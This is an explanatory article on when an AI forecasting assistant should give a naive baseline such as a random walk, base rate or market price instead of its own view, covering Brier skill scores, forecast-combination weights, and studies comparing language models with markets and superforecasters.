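# When an AI advisor should give the naive baseline instead of its own view

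## What a naive baseline is and what counts as an edge over it

A naive baseline is a forecast made by a simple fixed rule, without any judgment about the particular case. The rule might be that a value will stay the same as today, or that an event will happen as often as it has in the past. Forecasters mostly use baselines to judge other methods, since a method that can't beat the baseline adds nothing. But a baseline can also be given as the answer. People now ask AI assistants about exchange rates, share prices and elections, and on many of these questions the simple rule is hard to beat.

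Suppose someone expects a payment in euros and asks an assistant whether the euro will be higher against the dollar in three months. The assistant can give its own view, such as a 65% chance because it expects American interest rates to fall. It can give the baseline, which is about a 50% chance, with today's exchange rate as the central estimate and a range of several percent on either side. Or it can decline to forecast. The 65% is the better answer only if it is based on something that today's exchange rate doesn't already reflect.

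### The usual baselines

| Baseline | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (random walk) | The next value equals the latest one | The euro costs 1.10 dollars today, so 1.10 in three months |
| Seasonal repetition | The next value equals the latest one from the same season | Next January's sales equal last January's |
| Base rate | The probability equals the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred | Incumbents won 14 of the last 20 such races, so 70% |
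| Climatology | The long-run average or frequency for that place and time of year | Rain fell on 30% of past June days, so 30% for any June day |
| Market price | The value or probability that current trading implies | A contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins trades at 62 cents, so 62% |
| Index fund | Hold the whole market instead of chosen shares | Instead of picking five shares, buy a fund that holds all of them in proportion to their size |

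Each rule leaves out some feature of the data and fails when that feature matters. Plain persistence lags behind a strongly seasonal series, and a historical average removes the seasons altogether, which is why the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* recommends seasonal repetition for such data. The better rule also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. For a series that keeps returning to a steady average, with variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho_h$ between values $h$ steps apart, persistence has an expected squared error of $2s^2(1-\rho_h)$, against $s^2$ for the average. Persistence is therefore more accurate only when the correlation is above one half. For example, today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's, but the calendar average is better for a day six weeks away.

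Using a base rate requires choosing which cases count as similar. "All incumbents" and "incumbents during a recession" have different base rates, so the rule is simple only after someone has made that choice.

Unlike the other baselines in the list, the market price contains the views of everyone who trades, so only copying it is naive. For the euro question, the market baseline is strictly the forward rate, the price at which banks will agree today to exchange the currencies in three months. It differs from today's rate by roughly the gap between the two currencies' interest rates, usually a small amount over three months.

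The index fund is a baseline for a decision, while the others are baselines for a forecast. Trading on a forecast that is slightly better than the market's can still lose money after trading costs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use language models, therefore asks researchers to evaluate forecast quality separately from investment returns.

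### The random walk

A random walk is a series in which every step adds a fresh, independent shock to the last value:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The shocks average zero, so nothing in the past of the series hints at the direction of the next step. The best forecast for any number of steps $h$ ahead is therefore the latest value, $\hat y_{T+h|T} = y_T$. The uncertainty around it does grow. After $h$ steps the error is the sum of $h$ shocks, the variances of independent shocks add up, and the standard deviation of the forecast is

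$$\hat\sigma_h = \hat\sigma\sqrt{h}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the typical size of one step. The textbook page *Prediction intervals* lists this formula for the naive method, next to one for the historical average whose spread hardly depends on the horizon.

Say the euro moves by about 0.5% on a typical day. Three months have about 63 trading days, and the square root of 63 is just under 8, so the spread over three months is about 8 times 0.5%, or 4%. If the daily moves follow a bell curve, a rate that starts at 1.10 will end up between roughly 1.06 and 1.14 about two times in three. The chance of a rise of more than 4% is about 16%. So the person with the euro payment can learn a good deal from a baseline that doesn't predict a direction. Over a year, which is four times as long, the spread doubles to about 8%.

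Real prices only approximate a random walk, but *The forecaster's toolbox*, a set of notes on a standard forecasting textbook, says the naive method works remarkably well for many economic and financial series. It links this to the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. If traders could see that the euro was going to rise next week, they would buy now, and it would rise now instead. For exchange rates, the random walk has been notoriously hard to beat since the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested it against economic models in 1983.

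### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. It's hard to judge a forecaster from the score alone, because some questions are easier than others. If an event happens 2% of the time, anyone who always says 2% will score about 0.02.

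JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site from a working group of weather researchers, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. Its example of an invented year of rain forecasts shows why the comparison matters. Rain fell on 105 of the 365 days, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The forecaster was right 83% of the time, making 42% fewer errors than that rule.

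For probabilities the skill score works in the same way:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecast}}{\text{Brier score of the baseline}}$$

A forecast's skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes. A score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse.

Confidence with no information behind it makes a forecaster's score worse on average. If a coin is fair, someone who always says 50% for heads scores 0.5² = 0.25, whichever way it lands. Someone who always says 65% scores 0.35² = 0.1225 on heads and 0.65² = 0.4225 on tails, which averages 0.2725, or 0.25 + 0.15². Their skill relative to the 50% forecast is 1 − 0.2725/0.25 = −9%.

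The same algebra covers every yes-or-no question. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No choice of $p$ changes the $q(1-q)$ term. The other term is the penalty for being off, and it grows with the square of the distance between $p$ and $q$. On the coin, saying 55% adds a negligible 0.0025, while saying 80% adds 0.09.

A forecaster can even know something real and still lose to the baseline. Imagine two equally common kinds of day, with a 60% and a 40% chance of rain. The base rate is 50% and scores 0.25. A forecaster who sorts the days perfectly but says 80% and 20% scores 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Had the same forecaster said 60% and 40%, the score would have been 0.24, a small but real improvement. (How far to move from the baseline towards one's own view is the own-view weight, $w$, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the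 unaltered view.)

Brier (1950) introduced his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he wanted to give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In the same paper, he noted that a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another does best by stating the climatological probabilities. In his example of ten rain forecasts, rain fell three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42, which gives the forecasts a skill of about 55%. (His version runs from 0 to 2, so the modern scores are half of these.) But nobody knows beforehand that it will rain on exactly three days in ten. A forecaster who had repeated a 20% rate from older records would have scored 0.44, so a baseline from past data can be a little off.

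A short record is weak evidence for or against an edge. Over ten flips of a fair coin, a forecaster who always gives heads a 65% chance has about a 38% chance of outscoring one who always says 50%, because six heads are enough. Over a hundred flips, the chance is still about 7%.

### An edge over what, on what, and how far ahead

An advisor has an edge over a baseline when its expected error is lower on a given kind of question at a given horizon. A claim of an edge has no definite meaning unless it specifies the baseline, the kind of question, and the horizon.

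Suppose a forecaster's Brier score on a set of elections is 0.17, while the base rate scores 0.21 and the market price scores 0.15. The forecaster's skill is 19% against the base rate and minus 13% against the market. Whether the forecaster has an edge depends on which baseline the user could otherwise have used. A user who can look up the market price gains nothing from a forecaster who beats only the base rate.

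Weather forecasts show most clearly how an edge over a naive baseline shrinks as the lead time grows. For tomorrow, a modern forecast beats both climatology and "same as today" by a wide margin. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks how long the advantage lasts at ECMWF, the European weather centre. One skill score for its rain forecasts is down to 45% at a lead time of three to four days, and another, for rain probabilities, is down to 10% at about seven days. The two scores measure different things, so they can't be read as a single decline, but each falls as the lead time grows. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that an index for extreme temperatures keeps some skill up to week five, with the steepest drop just after week two. So an assistant asked about rain at a wedding should give the forecast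 if the wedding is tomorrow and the climatology if it is in five months.

That boundary moves as models improve. ECMWF brought machine-learning models into operation in 2025, and Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that these typically reduce medium-range errors by 5 to 15% compared with the physics-based models. For rain, the gain is worth half a day to a day of extra lead time. The baseline's accuracy also varies, because the weather is more changeable in some years than in others. Haiden's 2025 evaluation found that the error of the six-day forecast fell in the northern hemisphere even though persistence did worse. In the southern hemisphere persistence improved, which probably made the forecast look a little better.

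The kind of question can matter more than the choice of model. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that forecast industrial sensor data and divided each model's error by the error from repeating the seasonal pattern, so a score below one is an edge. The best model overall scored 0.35 on the air-production unit of a metro train and 0.92 on offshore drilling data. The average across all sources is therefore of little use for choosing a forecast for the drilling rig.

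### Irreducible uncertainty and missing knowledge

An assistant can be unsure for two different reasons. One is irreducible uncertainty about a future outcome, which no information available today would remove. The next flip of a fair coin is the pure case. The other is missing knowledge that a search could supply, for example when the central bank announced its decision this morning and the model's training data ended months ago.

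Xu and colleagues make the difference precise with an information set, which is everything available to the forecaster when making the forecast. A forecast is a probability given that set. A search enlarges the set, and news or a company filing can change the outlook before any change appears in the numbers. The irreducible part is the uncertainty that remains after every useful search.

The euro question involves both a future rate that no search can find and a current rate that the assistant can look up. An assistant that works from memory may not know today's rate, in which case it would carry forward a stale number and present it as the persistence forecast. An assistant therefore often needs to search before it can give the baseline correctly.

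When a forecaster fails to beat a baseline, it isn't always possible to tell whether the forecaster is too weak or the outcome is unpredictable. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, compared models that forecast activity in the mouse brain with two baselines, the last value and the past average. Beyond about a second and a half, the best model was no better than the average. The paper leaves open whether better models could forecast further ahead or whether the brain's own variability sets the limit. The same doubt applies to any failure to beat a baseline, because it shows only what one forecaster could do with one set of information.

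### Deferring and abstaining

Deferring means giving the baseline as the answer, or moving most of the way to it, and saying so. Asked about the euro, a deferring assistant might answer that the chance of a rise is about even, that a move of 4% either way would be ordinary, and that it is using today's rate as its forecast because it has no good reason to expect anything else. Abstaining means declining to give any forecast, for example by saying that exchange rates are unpredictable and referring the user to a professional. Both answers admit the lack of an edge, but abstaining leaves the user with no number to plan around, and they will probably supply one themselves.

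Deferring also differs from saying 50% whenever the future is unclear. The two give nearly the same answer for the euro only because the baseline there is close to 50%. If an outcome has occurred in 5% of similar cases, deferring means saying 5%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 if the base rate holds. Saying 50% gets a worse score of 0.25, more than five times as high.

### How training and instructions come in

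An assistant's training partly determines which of these answers it gives. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually put it through preference training, in which human or AI judges compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers get a higher predicted reward. This is a worry for forecasts because the judges see the answer months before the outcome, so they can reward a forecast for sounding knowledgeable but not for turning out right.

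The model's instructions also matter. Some come from the system prompt, which is text that the company deploying the assistant places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It might set the tone, restrict the topics or tell the model that it is a senior currency strategist. Telling the model that it is an expert, or asking it for professional advice, is called expert framing. This gives the model no new information about the euro, but it may well change how likely the model is to give its own view.

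## When theory says to give the baseline, adjust it or replace it

An assistant that knows the baseline can combine it with its own view. Suppose a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, implies a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. A language model that hasn't seen the price estimates 55%. The assistant can answer 70%, 55% or anything in between. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) start from this example in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* and derive how far the answer should move. That depends on more than which forecaster is more accurate overall, because the less accurate one may still correct some of the other's mistakes.

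The idea goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts*, by Bates and Granger (1969). When most statisticians and businessmen of the time had two forecasts of the same event, they tried to find the better one and discarded the other. Bates and Granger thought this was unwise if the goal was accuracy, because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each one's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower squared error than either. The weaker forecaster may know a fact that the other never considered, such as a speech that traders missed. Or both may have the same facts but make different assumptions about how those facts relate, in which case combining the forecasts doesn't always help.

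### How far to move

Write $g$ for the baseline, $f$ for the model's independent forecast and $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0). The disagreement is $d = f - g$, and the baseline's error is $e = g - y$. With an own-view weight of $w$, the answer is $g + wd$ and its error is $e + wd$. Squaring this and averaging over questions gives the expected Brier score:

$$B(g + wd) = B(g) + 2wM + w^2A, \qquad M = E[de], \quad A = E[d^2]$$

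$A$ is the average squared disagreement, which is large if the model is often far from the baseline. $M$ measures whether the model differs in the right direction. When the model is below a price that turns out to be too high, $d$ is negative and $e$ is positive, so their product is negative. The product is also negative when the model is above a price that turns out to be too low, so a negative $M$ means the model tends to correct the baseline's errors. If $M$ is zero, the disagreements are unrelated to those errors, and moving towards the model only adds noise.

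The score is lowest at

$$w^* = -\frac{M}{A}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \frac{M^2}{A}$$

The best weight on the model's forecast is roughly the share of the disagreement that proves correct. If the model is 15 percentage points below the market on many questions, and those events happen 1.5 points less often than the market implied, the best weight is 0.1.

Giving the model's view alone means setting $w$ to 1. This changes the baseline's score by $2M + A$, or $A(1 - 2w^*)$, so it improves on the baseline only if the best weight is above one half. In general, a positive weight improves on the baseline if it is less than twice the best weight, and larger weights do worse.

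| Best weight | Best answer if the market is at 70% and the model at 55% | The model's view alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Worse than the baseline |
| 0.1 | 68.5% | Worse than the baseline |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | Level with the baseline |
| 0.8 | 58% | Better than the baseline, worse than the blend |
| 1 | 55% | The best answer |

For the second row, suppose the typical disagreement is 20 points, so that $A$ is 0.2² = 0.04, and $M$ is −0.004. The best weight is then 0.1, and the answer on the rate cut is 68.5%. Over many such questions, the blend lowers the Brier score by 0.0004. Using the model's view alone raises it by 0.032, so an assistant that overrules the market worsens its score by 80 times as much as it could improve it by adjusting correctly.

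The gain can be larger. The overconfident rain forecaster in the previous section was always 30 points away from the base rate, but the actual frequency of rain was only 10 points away in the same direction, so the best weight is one third. That weight gives a gain of 0.01, which is 25 times the gain on the rate-cut questions.

### Learning the weight from past questions

Nobody knows $M$ and $A$ in advance, so someone has to estimate the weight from questions that have already resolved. If the baseline's Brier score is 0.15 and the other numbers are those of the rate-cut example, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.16 after 150 questions, so a true weight of 0.1 is hard to tell from zero. After $n$ questions, the estimation error adds about $0.15/n$ to the expected Brier score. The expected gain of 0.0004 outweighs this only after roughly 375 resolved questions.

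Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, discusses why a plain average of forecasts has often done better in practice than weights calculated to be optimal. The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights, which is enough only if the optimal weights would gain little to begin with. But a plain average isn't a safe default for an assistant whose baseline is much stronger than its own view. In the rate-cut example, it gives the assistant's view a weight of 0.5, five times the best weight, and makes the score 0.006 worse than the market's.

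Tiwari and colleagues deal with the noise by estimating the weight twice, once from all past questions and once from past questions with the same source of baseline, such as a particular market. The source's own estimate counts for a share

$$\frac{n}{n + 50}$$

where $n$ is the number of resolved questions from that source, and the global estimate makes up the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With 10 questions, the source's own estimate counts for 17%, with 50 it counts for half, and with 450 for 90%. Until 150 questions have resolved across all sources, the system returns the baseline unchanged. An advisor with no track record therefore defers. As a last step, the system recalibrates the blend, which means adjusting it so that events with a stated 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The researchers ran the whole procedure in date order, so that each forecast drew only on outcomes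 known when it was made.

Separate weights matter when the sources differ. Suppose the best weight is 0 for one market and 0.2 for another, and the questions are otherwise alike. A single weight of 0.1 captures only half the possible gain, because it adjusts the first market's forecast too much and the second's too little. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study comparing AI forecasters with markets at different points in a question's life, suggests also letting the weights depend on the timing and on how uncertain the market is.

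### What happened on 4,974 questions

The test by Tiwari and colleagues used 4,974 yes-or-no questions from nine sources. The baseline was a market price for some questions and a crowd forecast for others. For the rest, such as questions about economic data and share prices, it was usually an average of simple statistical models, including persistence. The researchers asked for independent forecasts from two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two of Meta's Llama models, all open-weight models that anyone can download. The models received the question, its date and the rules for resolving it, but had no access to search or the baseline.

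The best single model had a Brier score 24.94% higher (worse) than the baseline's, and the best mixture of the four models was 15.3% worse. But blending the models with the baseline gave a score 3.35% better than the baseline's (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The researchers had already corrected the baseline for its past biases, so that correction doesn't account for the improvement. More flexible ways of combining the forecasts, including one based on decision trees, did about as well as the simple weights.

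The gain came mostly from the weaker baselines. It was 0.0048 in Brier score on INFER, a crowd forecasting site, and 0.0037 on Manifold, a market that uses play money. It was 0.0004 on Polymarket, where traders bet real money, and 0.0003 on the share-price questions from Yahoo Finance, both too small to distinguish from zero. The models added almost nothing on the share-price questions although the baseline there scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

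The models' combined weight was also lower on busier questions. It averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants or the least trading, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. At a weight of 0.03, the answer on the rate cut would be 69.6%, which is close enough to the market price that an advisor could just give the market price in conversation. This is only a correlation, since busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways, but it held after controlling for the source, the time horizon and how extreme the baseline's probability was.

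The researchers also showed the models the baseline before asking for a forecast, which is how an assistant with a search tool often works.

| | Baseline hidden | Baseline shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the models' own forecasts | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Average distance from the baseline | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Best weight on the models | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| Gain from blending | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

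The models' own forecasts moved towards the baseline, which made them more accurate but less useful in the blend. The blend already contained the baseline, so the forecasts could add only half as much to it as before. An assistant should therefore write down its own forecast before it looks up the price. Separate tests are needed to measure how much weight a model actually gives to each number.

A model's stated confidence did not help decide when to give it more weight. When a question on which a model beat the baseline was paired with one on which it lost, the model's confidence was higher on the first 46% to 50% of the time, which is chance or slightly worse. An estimate based on the models' past results ranked such pairs correctly 68% of the time.

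All these results come from the period in which the researchers developed the method. On 1,173 later questions they had set aside, the gain was similar, 0.0023, but the interval, −0.0004 to 0.0049, included zero. They calculated that they needed about 1,800 separate events to confirm a gain of that size, but they had only 947. The forecasts were also retrospective, so a model might already have seen the answer. The researchers reduced that risk, but couldn't rule it out, by using only questions dated at least a month after a model's training data ended.

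### Models that can search

The four models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and none of them could look anything up. Tiwari and colleagues note that their experiments don't establish the same gains for frontier models or for models with search. Search could raise or lower the weight that a model's forecast should get. A model may find something that traders have missed, which would raise the weight. But it may also find only news that traders have already acted on, or the price itself, and then its forecast is no longer independent of the price.

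*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, provides some evidence from a system that searches the web and combines several runs of a language model. The system's developers hid market prices from it and later calculated the best blend of its forecasts with those prices. On questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best weight on the system was about 0.33 (interval 0.12 to 0.47), and the blend scored 0.106, better than both. In the formula, a weight of one third and a gap of 0.015 between the two scores imply an $A$ of 0.045 and a gain of 0.005, which matches the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106.

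On another set of market questions, from the public benchmark ForecastBench, the best weight was 0.87. The system scored 0.075 against the market's 0.097, and blending in the market price made the system's score slightly worse, at 0.079. With the same system, replacing the baseline was the right choice on these questions but would have been a mistake on the heavily traded ones.

Search accounted for much of the system's accuracy. On 64 markets that closed soon after the forecasts, it scored 0.10 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.36, which is worse than saying 50% every time. A model answering a current question from memory should probably give the baseline, even if it has forecast well with search.

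### Which baseline to start from

The formula takes the baseline as given, but a base rate depends on which past cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a well-known example in which 99% of the crowd at a rodeo got in without paying, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only person there who is both a former boy scout and a Canadian, so no record exists for other people like him. The chance that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class is used.

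Statistics can't settle the question for Alfred alone, and Roth and Tolbert don't claim otherwise. They argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models give very different probabilities for a sizeable share of cases, the outcomes of those cases will show that at least one model is wrong and can be used to correct it. Suppose one rule gives incumbents a base rate of 70% and another gives 45% across 200 past races, and incumbents won half of them. Sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the results clearly contradict the first rule but are consistent with the second. The same kind of evidence, outcomes where two forecasts disagreed, determines $w$.

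An assistant that answers many similar questions can run this check, although the person asking has only one case. It can tell that person which cases it counted. If two sensible reference classes give 45% and 70% and nobody has checked them, it can give both figures.

Where a market exists, its price isn't always the best baseline either. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares market forecasts of American flu hospitalizations with FluSight, a hub that collects forecasts from many models and combines them. The best blend of the two put no weight on the market. The comparison covers only 16 weekly markets, so the estimate of zero is rough, but the market also scored worse than most individual models submitted to the hub. For flu, an advisor giving the naive baseline should use the hub's combined forecast.

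### When the user knows something

A user may have information that neither the market nor the model has. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders. The objection is that an assistant that only repeats the share price tells this investor to ignore the best evidence in the conversation.

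The baseline is a forecast for someone without private evidence. If the user has some, their view can replace the model's in the formula. Few users have hundreds of resolved forecasts from which to estimate how much weight their view should get, so the assistant has to judge the evidence instead. It can ask what the user knows and consider whether the people who set the price are likely to know it too. A rumor from a popular news site deserves almost no weight, but a first-hand observation may deserve a lot.

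More capable models may give such evidence less weight. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial data for 50 cases and a hypothetical private estimate of each company's next earnings surprise. When the data included past returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate. That may well be correct, since a private estimate adds less when a model gets more out of public data, but the experiment measured only how far the forecasts moved, not how accurate they were.

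Even an accurate baseline can lead to a worse decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides whether to pay for more information before acting. Better advice can leave this person with worse results because it changes what else they find out. Someone who hears that a supplier makes 90% of its deliveries on time may skip the phone call that would have revealed a strike. So an assistant that gives a baseline should also say what the baseline leaves out and whether a quick check could change the answer.

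### If everyone repeats the price

A market price is informative because some traders gather information. If AI assistants persuade everyone to accept the price, traders may all stop doing so, and the price will no longer be informative enough for assistants to repeat.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices can't reveal all information when gathering it costs money. If they did, a trader who paid for information couldn't earn the money back, so nobody would pay, and prices would have nothing to reveal. But then the first trader to pay would make a profit. In the paper's model, the market settles between these extremes, at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Some traders pay for information, and random changes in supply keep the rest from inferring all of it from the price. The share who pay adjusts until the benefit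 of being informed equals the cost.

This makes the danger partly self-correcting. If some informed traders give up and copy the price, the price becomes less accurate, so research becomes more profitable and others have a reason to do it. An ordinary user who plans around a price without trading on it doesn't make it less accurate.

It's also doubtful that prices would improve if assistants gave their own views instead. In one of Shimao's simulated markets, traders who adopt AI that is better at analyzing public records rely less on their private clues. Once everyone has retrained, the precision of the new private information in prices falls about 16%, from 2.47 to 2.07. In another, the price becomes about 36% more informative for observers who can't do the analysis themselves, because it already reflects the AI's conclusions. These simulations suggest that the price could become a better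 baseline for most users while containing fewer new discoveries.

Users who consult the same assistant don't each add an independent opinion, either. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) treats agreement among copies of one AI agent as a single source. Averaging repeated runs can still make one model's forecast less erratic. In *AIA Forecaster*, the average of ten runs scored 0.114, against 0.118 for a single run. But the runs share the same training and blind spots.

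People can also copy each other without a market. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right with some probability above one half, and each sees what the earlier people did but not their clues. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt as well, even if their own clue is against it, because two apparent clues in favor outweigh one against. This starts an information cascade, in which the third person's choice reveals nothing about their clue, so the fourth person and everyone after them face the same situation.

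Cascades are often wrong. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formula in the paper gives about a 25% chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong choice, hardly better than the 30% for one person acting alone. If everyone could see the earlier clues as well as the choices, the group would eventually make the right choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

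An assistant can avoid hiding its clue by reporting its independent forecast next to its final answer. On the rate cut, it would say that the market is at 70%, that its own estimate before seeing the price was 55%, and that its record justifies lowering the market's figure to 68.5%. Anyone who later collects such answers can test the independent forecasts. A final answer of 68.5% alone would still slightly reflect the assistant's view, but rounding it to 70% would remove that information.

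### When the user has to act

People often ask for a forecast because they have to decide something. "About even" can sound like a refusal to help, while a best guess, even a poor one, at least favors one outcome.

But giving a guess too much weight can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose someone will lose $1,000 if the Federal Reserve cuts rates and can insure against the loss for $600. On average, the insurance is worth buying if the chance of a cut is above 60%. It is therefore worth buying at the market's 70% or the blended 68.5%, but not at the model's 55%. If the best weight for the model's estimate is 0.1, following that estimate alone is a mistake.

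The blend still gives a direction when the baseline doesn't. Suppose the assistant's own view is that the euro has a 65% chance of rising before the euro payment in the previous section. With a weight of 0.1 on that view, the blend is 51.5%. If the person has to choose between two equally costly and equally risky options, leaning towards a rise is reasonable. But with a spread of 4% over three months, a 51.5% chance of a rise corresponds to an expected rise of only about 0.15%, or 15 dollars on a payment worth 10,000. The unadjusted 65% would suggest about 150 dollars. By waiting instead of fixing the rate today, the person accepts a typical swing of 400 dollars in either direction, which is hard to justify for an expected 15 dollars.

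## Live forecasting records of language models against market prices

Researchers compared human experts with simple forecasting rules long before language models existed. The best-known comparison is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically forecast whether something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. On average, they did little better than someone who gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Crude rules that carried recent trends forward were more accurate than the experts.

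Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory, so people who retell this as proof that expertise is worthless go further than the evidence. Accuracy also fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead. In later tournaments with shorter-range questions, Tetlock and his colleagues found a small group of volunteers who kept outperforming the rest, and called them superforecasters. AI developers now measure their systems against these forecasters.

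Social scientists have had similar trouble forecasting in their own fields. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), teams of researchers used past data to forecast changes in matters such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple rules such as the historical mean or a random walk.

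A market price is usually much harder to beat than these rules. An AI system can therefore match superforecasters without showing that it can beat the price.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains and Tetlock helped to design. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. A program writes these from templates and regularly updated data. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER). Only Polymarket involves real money, but the benchmark treats the probabilities from all four as market prices.

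Developers can submit any system to the tournament leaderboard, including systems that search the web or combine several models. For each market question, the prompt includes the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. A separate baseline leaderboard tests plain models without the market price or tools.

Since forecasters answer different questions at different times, their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. On market questions, the tournament leaderboard therefore subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The average difference is the adjusted score, $a$. It is zero for a forecaster who is exactly as accurate as that price and negative for one who is more accurate. The leaderboard converts it into an index:

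$$\text{index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{a + C}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the average squared error of the market prices, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always forecasts 50% scores about 50.

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 over all questions against the model's 0.101. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

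They also found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market price on the market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of the 122 matched the price exactly. This was enough to outrank several newer models. Deferring to the price was a good policy for giving accurate answers, but it makes these results nearly useless as a test of forecasting ability.

GPT-4.5 was copying a price that was ten days old, so it would have done better to look up the current one. Bastani and colleagues expect models with search to start finding market prices without being told to, which would make the two leaderboards less distinct.

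### Level with the best human forecasters

Language models caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leader was Cassi, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

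A result like that is consistent with equality but doesn't establish it, because too little data can also produce a high p-value. The human data come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It adds that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

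Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied later that month with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a good database. A second post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, notes that AI developers get multiple attempts. With enough entries, the top one will owe its place partly to luck. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these facts about the benchmark's design can be checked. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old human forecasts.

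Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a comparison that avoids the problem of the old forecasts. Each season, ten professional forecasters and a field of bots answer the same new questions. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, while Metaculus hides them from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value is 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be common between two equally good teams.

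| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%.

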